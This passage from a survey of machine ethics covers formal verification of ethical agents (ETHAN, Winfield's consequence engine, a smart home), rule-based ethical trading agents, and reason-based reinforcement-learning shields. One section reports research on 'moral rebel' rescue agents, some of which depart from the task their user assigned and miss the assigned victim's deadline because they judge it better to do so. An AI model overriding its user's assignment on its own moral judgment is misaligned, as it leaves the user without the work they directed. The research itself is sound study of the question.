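Here □ means "at every point in every run" and B means "the agent believes". The model checker runs the program until it reads the lift sensor, follows one possible reading to the end, then goes back and follows the other. It does the same wherever a run can branch. If the robot ever uses the fire door without believing that both other routes are closed, the checker prints the steps that led there so a programmer can replay them.

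The search is certain to finish only if the program has a finite number of states, and each independent yes-or-no input can double that number. Programmers therefore check a small component separately or simplify the world around it.

The formula above also holds for a robot that never leaves its charging station, because it never uses the fire door. To rule this out, the programmer has to check a second property that uses ◇ ("eventually"), such as ◇at(ward).

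### Choosing the least bad plan

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues at the University of Liverpool applied this method to moral choice in ETHAN, a BDI programming language for uncrewed aircraft that they introduced in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (2013). They assume that the plans in the aircraft's library are ethical and follow the Rules of the Air, the aviation equivalent of a highway code. The moral ranking matters when no library plan applies, or when the agent has tried one and it has failed.

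The ETHAN agent then sends its goal and a list of moral concerns to a separate planner. The planner returns new plans, each labelled with the concerns it might violate, and the agent carries out the least bad one, even if all of them are bad. Arkin's governor, by contrast, would veto every plan that broke a prohibition.

An entry in the agent's policy has the form E(c, φ, i), which means that violating concern φ in context c has rank i. Higher ranks are worse. Each phase of flight is a context, so the same movement can violate a concern on the ground and be harmless in the air. To compare two plans, the agent finds the highest rank at which they differ and prefers the plan with fewer violations at that rank.

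In one scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. A crewed aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, there are lights on both sides, and a member of staff has strayed onto the ground to the right.

| Route | Concerns at risk, with ranks | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | damage to own aircraft (1), hitting runway lights (2) | 2 |
| Turn right | damage to own aircraft (1), hitting a person (3) | 3 |
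| Continue straight on | hitting a crewed aircraft (4) | 4 |

The agent turns left. If it had simply counted violations, it would have gone straight on, which puts only one concern at risk.

### What the checker confirmed about ETHAN

Dennis and colleagues ran the model checker on a different scenario, in which an unknown aircraft approaches head-on. The Rules of the Air require a right turn, but the intruder keeps coming. The planner then offers three plans:

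| Plan | Concerns at risk, with ranks |
|---|---|
| Turn left | φ₁, breaking the turn-right rule (2) |
| Return to base | φ₄, hitting an aircraft (4) |
| Emergency landing | φ₂, flying below 500 feet (2); φ₃, hitting objects on the ground (3); φ₄, hitting an aircraft (4) |

The agent turns left and, if that fails too, returns to base. For the check, the intruder could appear or disappear at any point, so the tool explored every pattern of plans succeeding and failing. Dennis and colleagues verified one formula for each concern. The formula for hitting an aircraft is

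- □(B concern(φ₄) → B others_violate([φ₄]))

This means that the agent selects a plan that risks hitting an aircraft only if every plan it has not yet tried carries that risk too. In the formula for φ₁, the list contains all four concerns, so the agent may break the turn-right rule only if every untried plan violates something at least as serious. Each formula took between 21 and 25 seconds to verify, and the tool explored 54 states.

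The four formulas do not cover the whole ranking. Suppose turning left has failed and a faulty agent chooses the emergency landing over returning to base. Returning to base is better because it violates only φ₄. All four formulas would still hold, however, because each has φ₄ on its list. Dennis and colleagues write that further formulas of this kind can establish that the agent always chooses the most ethical plan. Those formulas would have to compare the lesser violations as well as the worst one.

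The proof also assumes that the planner's labels are correct. In the prototype, the programmers wrote a stand-in planner for each scenario and supplied the labels themselves. The labels have no degrees, so a slight chance of scratching a wing counts the same as near-certain damage to it.

### The consequence engine

Alan Winfield's group in Bristol built a robot controller with a "consequence engine", which simulates each available action and scores the harm to the robot and to people nearby. Because the engine predicts the results of the robot's actions, the robot does not need a planner to label them. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), Dennis, Fisher and Winfield rebuilt the engine in a form they could model check.

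In the scenario, a robot is heading for a goal while two people walk towards a hole. The robot normally avoids collisions, but it can save a person by getting in the way. The engine keeps the actions that do the least harm to humans, and then, of those, the ones that do the least harm to the robot. The robot takes whichever remaining action brings it closest to its goal.

To keep the number of states finite, Dennis and colleagues replaced the laboratory floor with a five-by-five grid with the hole in the middle. The robot can move to any square in one step, and each person has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at each step. They also had to rewrite the engine. The original was a Python program that added up weighted scores, and the new version ranks harms to humans strictly above harms to the robot.

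The checker confirmed that the robot always reaches its goal. It could not confirm that nobody falls into the hole, because the hole sometimes lies between the robot and the person. Dennis and colleagues therefore verified a weaker property for each person: if the robot believes that the person is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, the person does not fall in.

They then passed the same model to PRISM, a checker that computes probabilities. The first person never falls into the hole, but the second falls in with a probability of 0.71875, even though the weaker property holds for both. The robot's first move always takes it to the far corner, before it can tell that anyone is in danger. Whenever both people then need help at once, the hole blocks its way to the second. The robot has no safe path in those cases, so the weaker property requires nothing of it.

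These probabilities are also a poor guide to the real robots, which rescued at least one of two robots playing humans in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the crude grid, along with the different way the simulated people move.

The other check removed the grid. The engine chose among four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of four outcomes: a human falls into the hole, the robot falls into the hole, a human collides with something, or the robot collides with something. That makes 16 possibilities per action and 16⁴ = 65,536 in all. The checker confirmed that the engine selects an action that makes a human fall into the hole only if every other action does too. It selects one that makes the robot fall in only if every other action would make a human or the robot fall in, or make a human collide with something.

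This result is more general than the grid result because it holds whatever the world is like, but it is narrower because it covers only the choice among predicted outcomes, not whether the predictions are right. The paper gives no state counts or run times for either check.

Dennis and colleagues note that the engine cannot let a robot come slightly too close to a person to avoid its own destruction, and that it rates an outcome as equally bad in every context. They also note that it simulates one action at a time, so it may lead the robot into a situation where only unethical actions remain.

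### How the cost grows with the number of options

The 2015 proof applies to a rewritten engine, and a programmer could have introduced or removed a fault while rewriting it. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues reduced this risk in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019) by writing the moral component of a working robot in a belief-desire-intention (BDI) library for Python and translating it automatically for the checker. Their test rules were Asimov's three laws of robotics, which put protecting humans first, obeying orders second and self-protection third.

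The checker supplied every possible result of comparing the robot's options under each law. For the third law, for example, it confirmed that the robot picks the option more dangerous to itself only if the alternative puts the human in more danger or takes the robot further from what a human ordered.

| Check | States | Time per property |
|---|---|---|
| ETHAN, intruder aircraft | 54 | 21–25 seconds |
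| Asimov robot, two options | 1,192 | 43–52 seconds |
| Asimov robot, three options, any comparison results | not finished | stopped after a week |
| Asimov robot, three options, consistent comparisons only | 1,708,076 | 64–76 hours |

Adding a third option increased the verification time from a minute to several days. With two options, there is one comparison under each law, with three possible results (better, worse or equal), so the three laws give 3³ = 27 combinations. With three options, there are three comparisons under each law, so there are 3⁹ = 19,683 combinations, before counting the robot's extra rules about walking and waiting.

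Bremner and colleagues also checked that the robot eventually selects some option. This check failed at first because the checker tried circular comparisons, where the first option beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. The program finds no best option in such a case and selects nothing.

They then assumed that comparisons are always consistent, and the property held. The assumption is reasonable for distances, and they give informal proofs of it. They also suggest installing a monitor that watches the robot in use and reacts if the assumption fails, because the robot is then in a state nobody has verified.

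### Obeying the rules and having the right rules

*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) points out two kinds of mistake a designer can make. The program may not follow the stated rules, or the rules may not express people's values. Both can happen even with small sets of rules. GenEth, a program that learns moral preferences from ethicists' judgments, needed 13 separate regions to cover the comparisons in one fairly simple case.

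*Specifying Agent Ethics* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of property. One is that the mechanism is correct, which often means that it always picks the least unethical option according to its own theory. The other is that the designers identified the right rules.

A checker can prove that a program follows its ranking, because both are written down and a few options can be labelled in only finitely many ways. Proving that the ranking matches what people want would require a complete record of what they want, which nobody has. If somebody wrote one, a checker could compare the program with it, but the record would be another set of rules that might be wrong.

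The ETHAN paper contains an accidental example of the difference between obeying a ranking and having the right one. In the program listing for the brake failure, damage to the agent's own aircraft has rank 4 and hitting a crewed aircraft has rank 1, the reverse of the order in the text. This is probably a misprint, since the agent in the text turns left. An agent that used those ranks would drive straight at the crewed aircraft and still pass any check that it obeys its own ranking. The check would expose the mistake only if its formulas were based on the order of concerns in the intended policy, not the order in the code.

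For the second kind of property, designers describe a scenario, decide what the right action would be and check whether the agent takes it. In an example Dennis and Fisher give from the 2016 journal article on ETHAN, an aircraft has to make an emergency landing. It may have up to four sites: an empty field, an empty public road, a field with power lines and a field with people in it. The checker tried every combination of available sites (15 if at least one is available) and confirmed, for instance, that the aircraft lands on the road only when there is no empty field.

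This search is complete for the four sites, but it cannot cover sites that nobody included, such as a lake or a school playground. The answers also depend on how finely the planner labels the sites. In the 2024 summary, the road and the power lines have the same label, damage to property, so the policy ranks them equally. The 2013 labels also recorded that the aircraft could hit the power lines, and the agent preferred the road.

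Testing rules on scenarios can reveal errors, but it cannot prove that the rules are right in every case. Each test also needs an agreed answer, which many trolley problems lack.

### The house that would not evacuate

Some designers argue that if the people affected approve a system's values and priorities, the system is correct by construction and needs no further check. Dennis and Fisher reply with a case from their own work on Juno, a model-checkable version of the HERA library. In this case, a smart home that follows the doctrine of double effect can turn on the lights and try to evacuate people. They wanted to verify that it always tries to evacuate people when there is a fire, at any time of day.

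In a simplified version of the model, people's safety is worth 10, and having the lights on is worth −1 because it uses electricity. At night, people can leave only if the lights are on. The principle of double effect forbids turning them on to evacuate everyone, because having the lights on is a bad effect and a means to people's safety. The house therefore does not evacuate anyone, even though the plan has a total value of 9 and seems obviously right.

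The reasoning mechanism worked correctly. Each entry in the model looks sensible by itself, so a person could easily approve the list without noticing the conflict. A daytime test would not have revealed it either, since people can then see without the lights.

The researchers who built Juno could not agree on a solution. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a separate consequence of having the lights on, so that it would still count against the plan but would no longer be a means to anyone's safety. This change would not be quite enough in the simplified model, because the doctrine also requires at least one intended effect with a positive value. The model lists people leaving the house as the intended effect of evacuation but gives a value only to their being safe, so a designer would have to list safety as intended too.

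### Verification work since 2025

Recent projects have extended the range of rules that a tool can check. Ghosh and Smith (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, automatically build a model in which each action is obligatory, permissible or forbidden, and then test it with queries in temporal logic. Labelling actions as obligatory lets a designer check whether the agent does what it must. A ranking of violations can express this only if neglecting a duty counts as a violation. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes Ghosh and Smith's case study, an uncrewed aircraft, and says their method also covers changing surroundings and multiple agents. The paper itself proposes applying ethical verification throughout an AI system's development, which it calls "raising".

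*A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation of Risk-Based Ethical Decision Making Models* (2025) uses Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places to represent the steps of a process. It also uses fuzzy logic, which suits risks better than ETHAN's yes-or-no labels because a statement can be true to a degree. The paper describes an "ethical Turing test" that other researchers proposed for the second kind of property. An ethicist and the machine face the same dilemmas, and the machine passes if enough of its answers match the ethicist's. The result depends on which ethicist and dilemmas the testers choose.

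If an agent learns its users' priorities after delivery, a check made beforehand no longer covers the rules it follows. Dennis and Fisher suggest that such an agent could store the learned priorities as explicit rules, test them on standard scenarios whenever they change, and alert someone if the results conflict with the expected answers.

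## Demonstrations and simulations with programmed agents

Cointe and colleagues tried out the ethical judgment process in programmed agents. They began with the Robin Hood program, which makes a single decision, and went on to agents that trade on a simulated stock market. Other researchers have since run several kinds of moral agent through the same rescue missions, which gives some evidence about what each test adds.

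### Robin Hood as a logic program

The Robin Hood program uses answer set programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and if-then rules and a solver works out what follows from them. The facts are Robin's beliefs, for example that Paul is poor and Prince John is rich. Cointe and colleagues entered these beliefs by hand because they did not implement the stage that turns the state of the world into beliefs.

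An agent in the program can give, steal, tax, court or wait. The value supports classify giving as generous and stealing and taxing as ungenerous. Under Robin's moral rule, a generous act towards a poor person is moral. The solver derives from this that giving to Paul is moral and that taxing him is immoral.

The code distinguishes between actions that a rule rates as immoral and actions that no rule rates. This is why Robin may rob Prince John. The theft is ungenerous, but the prince isn't poor, and the published verdicts do not count it as immoral.

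Those verdicts cover five gifts, four thefts, courting Marian and waiting. None of these actions satisfies the top principle, perfAct, so the agent chooses by dutNR, which only the gift to Paul satisfies. In their later market programs, Cointe and colleagues define dutNR as satisfied by an action that is possible, moral and not undesirable.

On that definition, the program recommends the gift only because Robin does not dislike giving to Paul. If he did, the gift would fail dutNR, and the program would move on to desNR, which accepts wanted actions that no rule rates as immoral. The program would then recommend robbing Prince John, robbing Peter or courting Marian. The principle dutFst ("duty first") would presumably still accept the gift, but it ranks below desNR.

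The same three actions would become rightful if Robin lost his money. Only an agent who is not poor can give, so none of the five gifts in the table would be possible. No remaining action satisfies perfAct or dutNR, and desNR accepts the two thefts and the courtship.

Robin's own gift to Paul would have this effect, because giving makes the recipient rich and the giver poor. Cointe and colleagues evaluate only one moment, but if a programmer updated the beliefs and ran the program again, Paul would be rich and Robin would be too poor to give. Robin wants to steal from anyone rich, so robbing Paul would then be rightful, assuming that only Paul's poverty had ruled it out before.

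Boissier and colleagues use a different Robin Hood in a 2018 project report. This Robin wants to give to the poor, and his only principle accepts an action if and only if it is feasible, wanted and moral by at least one rule. The principle accepts giving to a poor peasant but rejects courting Marian, because no rule rates courting her as moral. Boissier and colleagues add that courting her becomes ethical if the gift is impossible, but this does not follow from the principle as stated. Courting would still lack a moral rating, so Robin would have no rightful action. He needs a second principle to fall back on, like desNR in the 2016 program, to get the result they describe.

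### Judging Little John

Robin can also use the program to judge other people, as he does when Little John gives to Peter. Cointe and colleagues distinguish three kinds of judgment by how much the judge knows about the other agent.

In a blind judgment, Robin knows only what Little John did. He runs the process with his own beliefs, desires, rules and principles, and calls the act ethical if it is among the actions he finds rightful. Robin's only rightful action is giving to Paul, so he condemns Little John's gift to Peter. This standard is harsh, because Robin would also have judged Little John unethical for simply waiting, even if Little John had no money to give.

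In a partly informed judgment, Robin replaces some of his own information with Little John's. Borrowing Little John's beliefs is enough to reverse the verdict on the gift. A judge can also borrow another agent's moral rules and values. For example, a patient can judge a doctor by the medical code without being bound by it himself. If the judge borrows the other agent's principles and their ranking, he can estimate how that agent would judge him.

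In a fully informed judgment, Robin uses all of Little John's beliefs, desires, rules and principles, so he reproduces Little John's entire decision. In the 2017 French article, Cointe and colleagues suggest using this kind of judgment to check whether an agent follows the ethics it has publicly declared. An agent with terrible rules can pass this check. For example, if taxing the poor were moral under Prince John's rules, he could tax Paul and be ethical by his own standards.

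Cointe and colleagues leave open how a judge obtains another agent's beliefs. If Robin has to rely on what Little John tells him, Little John can excuse any gift by claiming he thought the recipient was poor.

### An ethical trader on a simulated market

Agents in a stock market have many decisions to make as circumstances change. *Multi-Agent Based Ethical Asset Management*, by Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, describes a market where agents place orders to buy or sell shares. If one agent offers 13 shares and another wants only 8 at that price, 8 are sold and the other 5 remain on offer.

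The 2016 run has ten random traders for each asset, eight speculators and two ethical agents. Each agent starts with a random portfolio worth about 500 euros. The random traders simulate the background activity of a real market. Cointe and colleagues chose these numbers to create enough trading opportunities in a simulation that runs on a laptop.

The speculators compare a share's average price over the last 20 minutes with its average over the last 40. They buy if the shorter average is higher, which means the price is rising, and otherwise they sell. They do the opposite when the price is more than two standard deviations from the 20-minute average. The ethical agents use the same strategy to decide which trades they want, and then apply moral rules and principles.

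Under the agents' rules, acting in line with environmental values is moral. Legrand, which makes electrical equipment, has an FSC label, and the agents count trading its shares as supporting environmental reporting. Trading shares in EDF, the French electricity company, which produces nuclear energy, is both moral and immoral under these rules.

The agents have three principles, given here from the most preferred to the least:

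| Trade | Moral, not immoral, wanted | Not immoral, wanted | Moral, not immoral, not unwanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDF | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| Legrand, when the strategy favours the trade | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Another company, when the strategy favours the trade | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Legrand, when the strategy favours neither buying nor selling | rejects | rejects | accepts |

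All three principles reject anything immoral, so one bad rating is enough to exclude EDF, and the ethical agent whose portfolio Cointe and colleagues plot never trades it. The agent trades Legrand most because only Legrand trades that fit its strategy satisfy the top principle. It trades other companies' shares when it cannot make a moral trade, for example when the strategy is to buy Legrand but the agent has no money left, or to sell Legrand but it has no Legrand shares.

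The result for EDF follows from the rules, so the run confirms that the program applies them but is not further evidence for the model. The run also reveals an odd consequence of rating trades instead of holdings. An agent that receives EDF shares at the start can never sell them, although an investor who objected to nuclear energy would probably want to. Buying and selling Legrand shares both count as moral, so an agent can satisfy its top principle by repeatedly trading the same shares.

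Cointe and colleagues say they cannot yet measure what ethical behaviour costs in financial performance, because that would require a realistic trading strategy. They also do not know how a population of ethical agents would affect the market. They do not compare the ethical agents' returns with those of the speculators, who would be a natural baseline because they use the same strategy without the moral stages.

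### A larger market run

Cointe and colleagues repeat the demonstration in their 2017 French article with 50 random traders, 10 speculators without ethics and 10 ethical agents, who trade four shares. They add up the trades from ten 30-minute simulations. The totals evidently cover only the ethical agents, since the random traders deal in every share.

| Company | Purchases | Sales | Share of all trades |
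|---|---|---|---|
| AB Science | 6,242 | 5,928 | 23% |
| Accor | 7,665 | 7,349 | 29% |
| EDF | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Legrand | 12,948 | 12,284 | 48% |

With EDF excluded, an agent with no preference among the other three companies might make about a third of its trades in each. Legrand's share is 48%, so the moral rules may have raised it by about 15 percentage points. Confirming this would require the same figures for the speculators, because the strategy might have favoured Legrand anyway.

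More than half the trades are in companies that no rule rates. The agents treat these companies as acceptable because they know nothing that counts against them. One example of a moral rule in the 2016 paper is that investing in a company that will test on animals is not moral. With that rule, the agents might have had to avoid AB Science, which develops drugs.

The missing tie-break in the printed 2017 code also makes the preference for Legrand hard to interpret. A wanted Legrand trade also satisfies the principle that accepts a wanted Accor trade, so both are rightful under the printed rules. The article ranks a further principle, based on Aristotle, highest, which may restore the preference in some cases. Where it does not, an agent could choose Accor even when a moral and profitable Legrand trade was available.

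### From single judgments to trust

An agent that has to choose trading partners needs to judge a whole record of behaviour. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2017), in *Coopération entre agents autonomes fondée sur l’éthique*, extend the judgment process to do this. The judge classifies each action it observes as conforming to its own ethics or not, and then calculates

- score = total weight of conforming actions / total weight of all observed actions

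The judge converts the score into an "image" of the other agent. In the 2018 project report, Boissier and colleagues label an agent "improper" if its score is below 0.4, "neutral" from 0.4 up to 0.6 and "congruent" above that. If the image reaches the judge's threshold for trust, the judge adds the belief that it can trust the agent. A judge can also keep separate images for separate sets of rules, so it can trust an agent on environmental matters but not on honesty.

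The weights let a designer express attitudes such as forgiveness. Suppose an agent made five bad trades and then five good ones. With equal weights, it scores 5/10 = 0.5, which is neutral. If the judge counts each of the last five trades three times, the score is 15/20 = 0.75, and the judge considers the agent congruent. Boissier and colleagues represent tolerance by a low moral threshold that the judge keeps until it has seen enough actions.

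Forming an image and trusting somebody are actions, so moral rules can apply to them. Boissier and colleagues give the example that it is immoral to build trust without tolerance and forgiveness. Trust can also be a condition in a rule, such as a rule against behaving dishonestly towards an agent one trusts to be honest.

One simulation used a market with six assets and random starting portfolios. It included random traders and three groups of ethical agents, each group with a different theory of the good. One ethical agent gave each of the other agents a score. Agents with the same ethics kept similar scores, while the scores of most others slowly approached values that depended on their behavior.

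Some random traders' scores stayed at exactly 0 or 1 because they had to trade particular assets and so could do nothing the judge would count as moral, or nothing it would count as immoral. A trader that places random orders can therefore get a perfect score if its assigned company has the right label. Boissier and colleagues acknowledge that the model scores only whether behaviour conforms to an ethics, not the intentions behind it. This limits how far the score supports trust, because the same trader might behave quite differently with another asset.

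Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2020), in *Ethics-Based Cooperation in Multi-agent Systems*, present the images as a basis for trust and cooperation. The test in the project report shows that scores settle at plausible values, but not that agents choose better partners or get better results together when they use the scores.

### Rescue agents that depart from their orders

In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) switch one test on or off while keeping everything else the same, using five agents in simulated search and rescue. The market demonstrations never do this. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues call an agent a moral rebel if it can depart, for moral reasons, from a task its user has assigned.

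Each mission takes place on a grid of 20 by 20 cells with one rescue vehicle, five victims and five hazard zones of 4 by 4 cells. The user assigns one victim to the vehicle. The vehicle must pick that person up within 45 time units and bring them to a safe haven in the corner. It holds two people. The agents that look for other victims consider only those within five cells. Entering a hazard cell violates a norm.

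All five agents use the same planner and start with the same task. They differ in when they change the plan on the way:

- The Amoral agent follows the assignment and ignores both hazards and other victims.
- The Utilitarian agent makes a detour for another victim if this raises its utility score.
- The Deontic agent follows the assignment but avoids hazards.
- The Utilitarian-Deontic (UD) agent makes detours and avoids hazards.
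- The Dutiful agent does the same but refuses a detour that would make it miss the assigned victim. It also makes at most one detour per mission.

For a possible detour to victim v, let s be the current state and s′ the predicted state after picking v up. With U for the utility score, the last two agents accept the detour under these conditions:

- UD: Allowed(s, v) ∧ U(s′) > U(s)
- Dutiful: Allowed(s, v) ∧ CanStillSucceed(s, v) ∧ U(s′) > U(s)

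The Dutiful agent makes a detour only if the detour is morally allowed, compatible with the assignment and worth making. Like Bratman's compatibility filter, the second test removes options that the agent could not carry out alongside an existing commitment.

In the illustrative case, the user assigns the agent to pick up John, and another victim, Sheila, is close to the route. The Utilitarian and UD agents turn aside for Sheila and miss John's deadline. The Dutiful agent drives past her, picks up John and then has time to collect a third victim, Max.

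### What each test added

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues ran every agent on the same 1,000 random missions under two conditions. In the first, entering a hazard cell takes six time units instead of one. In the second, it takes no extra time but still violates the norm. They measured whether the agent saved the assigned victim, how many people it saved in all, how often it entered a hazard cell and how long the mission took.

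| Agent | Assigned victim saved, slow hazards | Assigned victim saved, no extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Amoral | 72.6% | 100% |
| Utilitarian | lowest of the five | 63.3% |
| Deontic | 81.3% | 81.1% |
| UD | low | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | 81.2% | 81.1% |

The three agents with the hazard norm never violated it. When hazards were slow, the Dutiful agent saved the most people on average, and its missions were much shorter than those of the Utilitarian and UD agents. Without the time penalty, it saved 1.54 people per mission, compared with 1.36 for the UD agent. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues conclude that keeping commitments is a separate part of moral rebellion, and that combining utility with norms is not enough to produce it.

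With slow hazards, the Deontic agent saves the assigned victim more often than the Amoral one. The norm appears to help because the Amoral agent takes short routes through slow ground. The Amoral agent could have taken any route the Deontic agent took, so an amoral agent that minimised time instead of distance should have done at least as well.

Without the time penalty, the Amoral agent saves all 1,000 assigned victims, while the Deontic agent, constrained by the norm, fails to save 189. Most of these 189 may have been inside a hazard zone. Five zones of 16 cells cover about 18% of the grid on average, after allowing for overlaps, so if the program scatters the victims evenly, about 18% of them lie where the norm forbids the agent to go. Whether failing to save them is acceptable depends on the reason for the norm. If hazards endanger the victims already on board, staying out may be right,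 but if they could only scratch the vehicle, the filter is much too strict.

The advantage of the Dutiful agent over UD is large, but it may not come entirely from keeping commitments. The utility score is

- U = 100 × rescued + 50 × carrying − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time

Suppose Sheila is five steps away over safe ground. Picking her up adds 50 for carrying her and subtracts 5 for time, a gain of 45, so the UD agent goes to her. If John later dies because of the detour, that subtracts 100, for a total change of −55. The agent does not count his death because it predicts only until it picks Sheila up. A utilitarian agent that predicted John's death would refuse this detour even if it had no commitment to him.

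Checking whether the assignment can still succeed also makes the agent look further ahead, which would help explain why an additional restriction increased the total number of people saved. Separating the effect of the restriction from the effect of looking further ahead would require a utilitarian agent that simulates the whole mission before it decides. The Dutiful and UD agents also differ in the limit of one detour, so the experiment does not completely isolate the commitment test.

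The other tests are also less distinct in the program than their names suggest. The UD agent's moral test requires only that a victim be outside hazard zones, and even the Utilitarian agent considers only such victims. The hazard norm therefore changes the UD agent's route, but not which victims it is willing to pick up. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues also note that their rules for changing plans refer to victims and hazards, and that other kinds of work would need new rules.

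The averages also hide cases in which the agent saves fewer people because it keeps its commitment. Suppose John is so far away that reaching him leaves no time for anyone else, while Sheila and Max are both close to the vehicle. The Dutiful agent saves John, although it could have saved Sheila and Max instead. Its commitment test is a hard filter, so the agent will not abandon the victim the user happened to assign, however many others it could save.

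## Learning agents whose options pass through a moral module

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues wrote the rules by which their rescue vehicles change plans. A learning agent works out for itself how to act, so its designers have no list of plans to check in advance. They can influence what it learns to aim for or limit what it may do at each moment.

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions in an environment and receives a numerical reward after each one. Over many attempts, it learns a policy, a choice of action for every state, that maximizes its expected total reward.

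### Rewards and shields

A designer can build morality into the reward, for example by taking points from a delivery robot whenever it knocks somebody over. Any finite penalty fails to prevent this when a delivery earns more points than the penalty takes away.

A shield instead removes the actions that break a rule, however much reward they would bring, and the robot then chooses among the rest using the values it has learned.

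In *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019) argue for restricting decisions with explicit social and moral norms. Adjusting the rewards might be enough for a full moral agent if morality depended only on consequences. But they deny that autonomous systems are full moral agents, and they do not think common-sense morality depends only on consequences.

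Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, add that a moral reward requires designers to put a number on moral quality and decide how it trades off against the task. An agent trained this way can also justify an action only by its estimate that the action would earn the most reward. They propose a robot that derives its shield from moral reasons and learns those reasons from criticism.

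### Default rules at the bridge

The robot has to carry a parcel over a river by a narrow bridge. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the robot pulls them out. If the robot walks into somebody on the bridge, that person falls in too. Two facts are therefore morally relevant: somebody is on the bridge (B), and somebody is drowning (D). The robot has a rule for each:

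- δ₁: B → wait
- δ₂: D → rescue

These are default rules, which hold unless something stronger overrides them. Baum and colleagues take the logic from the philosopher John Horty. It has a set of facts W, a set of rules, and a priority order in which δ₁ < δ₂ means that δ₂ takes precedence. A scenario is any set of rules on which the robot might act. A rule is binding in a scenario S if it meets three conditions:

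- It is triggered: its premise follows from W and the conclusions of the rules in S.
- It is not conflicted: W and those conclusions do not rule out its own conclusion.
- It is not defeated: no triggered rule with higher priority has a conclusion that, given W, rules out its own.

A scenario is proper if it contains exactly the rules binding in it. The robot's obligations are the conclusions of those rules.

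Suppose one person is drowning to the south and another is standing on the bridge between the robot and the drowning person. The robot first looks for a step that satisfies both its duty to rescue and its duty to wait. Rescuing requires a step south, and waiting rules out only that step. The robot therefore adds to W that it cannot both wait and rescue.

If the robot has not ranked its rules, {δ₁} and {δ₂} are both proper scenarios, because waiting and rescuing rule each other out, so accepting either rule leaves the other conflicted. The robot picks one of the two scenarios at random. If it ranks δ₂ above δ₁, δ₂ defeats δ₁, and {δ₂} is the only proper scenario.

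The robot then builds the shield. Let First(φ, s) be the set of steps with which it can begin an action of type φ in state s. The permitted steps are

- Shield(s) = the intersection of First(φ, s) over all obligations φ in the chosen scenario

For {δ₁}, the robot may move left, right or up, try to pull somebody out of the water, or stand still. For {δ₂}, it may only step south. The robot takes the permitted action with the highest learned value.

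The shield can never be empty, because if the duties in a scenario had no first step in common, the robot would have recorded that they exclude each other, and the scenario would not be proper. But this check covers only the next step. Suppose the robot had separate duties to rescue two people drowning at opposite ends of the south shore. Both rescues might begin with the same step south, so the robot would find no conflict until the routes divided.

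This test is more lenient than Cointe and colleagues' test, in which an action counts as moral only if some rule rates it as good. When nobody is on the bridge or in the water, no rule is triggered and every step passes. When there is a duty, the shield removes every step that does not serve it, so the robot does its duty even if it has learned to value only deliveries.

### Correcting the robot's reasons

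The robot starts with no rules. When it neglects a duty, a moral judge (a person or a program) tells it what it should have done and why. If it waited while somebody was drowning (D), the correction is the pair (rescue, D). The robot adds the rule D → rescue if it does not already have it, then ranks it above every rule in the scenario on which it acted.

One correction settles the bridge case but may also settle others, because the robot ranks the rule above every rule it was following at the time, including those unrelated to the mistake. Contradictory corrections are a worse problem, because if one judge puts rescue first and another puts waiting first, each rule defeats the other and neither can bind the robot. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to later research and report no experiments.

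They also distinguish internal from external justification. An action is internally justified if the agent's reasons support it, and externally justified if the reasons that in fact exist support it. The shield ensures that the robot's actions are internally justified, but their external justification depends on whether the judge has taught the robot good reasons.

### Experiments with the reason-based robot

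In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) built the robot and tested it on a simulated seven-by-seven grid. The robot has three neural networks. One learns to deliver parcels, one learns to rescue people, and one predicts which steps would push somebody off the bridge. The duty at the bridge is now to avoid pushing anybody, so the robot may walk onto an occupied bridge if it does not collide with the person there. The judge, a program with fixed rules, trained the robot to put rescue first.

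The robot learned both rules and the intended ranking. In 1,000 test runs it delivered every parcel. Somebody was in the water in 631 runs, and the robot rescued them each time. It also pushed 44 people off the bridge, the same as the number of runs in which it detected a conflict between its two duties.

For comparison, Dargasz trained an agent purely by reward, using a method by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that calculates how much weight the moral rewards need for the best policy to put morality first. This agent also delivered every parcel. It rescued someone in all 874 runs in which somebody was in the water, and it pushed nobody.

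The difference in the number of rescues is weak evidence of moral quality, because the reward-trained agent had learned where a person was going to fall in and waited there, while the reason-based robot often delivered its parcel before anybody fell. The pushes matter more. In this environment, a drowning person can survive a delay of one step, so the reward-trained agent let the other person leave the bridge and still arrived in time. The reason-based robot's duty is to rescue people as fast as possible, so waiting even one step would breach it. A duty to arrive before the person drowns would not have conflicted with the duty at the bridge, but the robot would have to estimate how much time it had.

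Dargasz defends the ranking by arguing that the judge does not know how soon somebody will drown or how likely a collision is to push somebody in. She tested the same robot with the time to drowning and the effect of a collision both left to chance, starting each run in the dilemma. A collision had a 50% chance of pushing the person off.

| Chance of drowning at each step | Rescues in 1,000 runs | People pushed off the bridge |
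|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 761 | 456 |
| 0.11 | 719 | 458 |
| 0.30 | 413 | 450 |

Dargasz counts it as an advantage that the reason-based robot has the same priorities at 0.10 and 0.11. The difference has no moral importance, but it might change a reward-trained agent's behaviour. However, the robot's priorities would also stay the same at 0.30 or 0.90, and Dargasz accepts that this indifference to likely consequences can be seen as a significant limitation.

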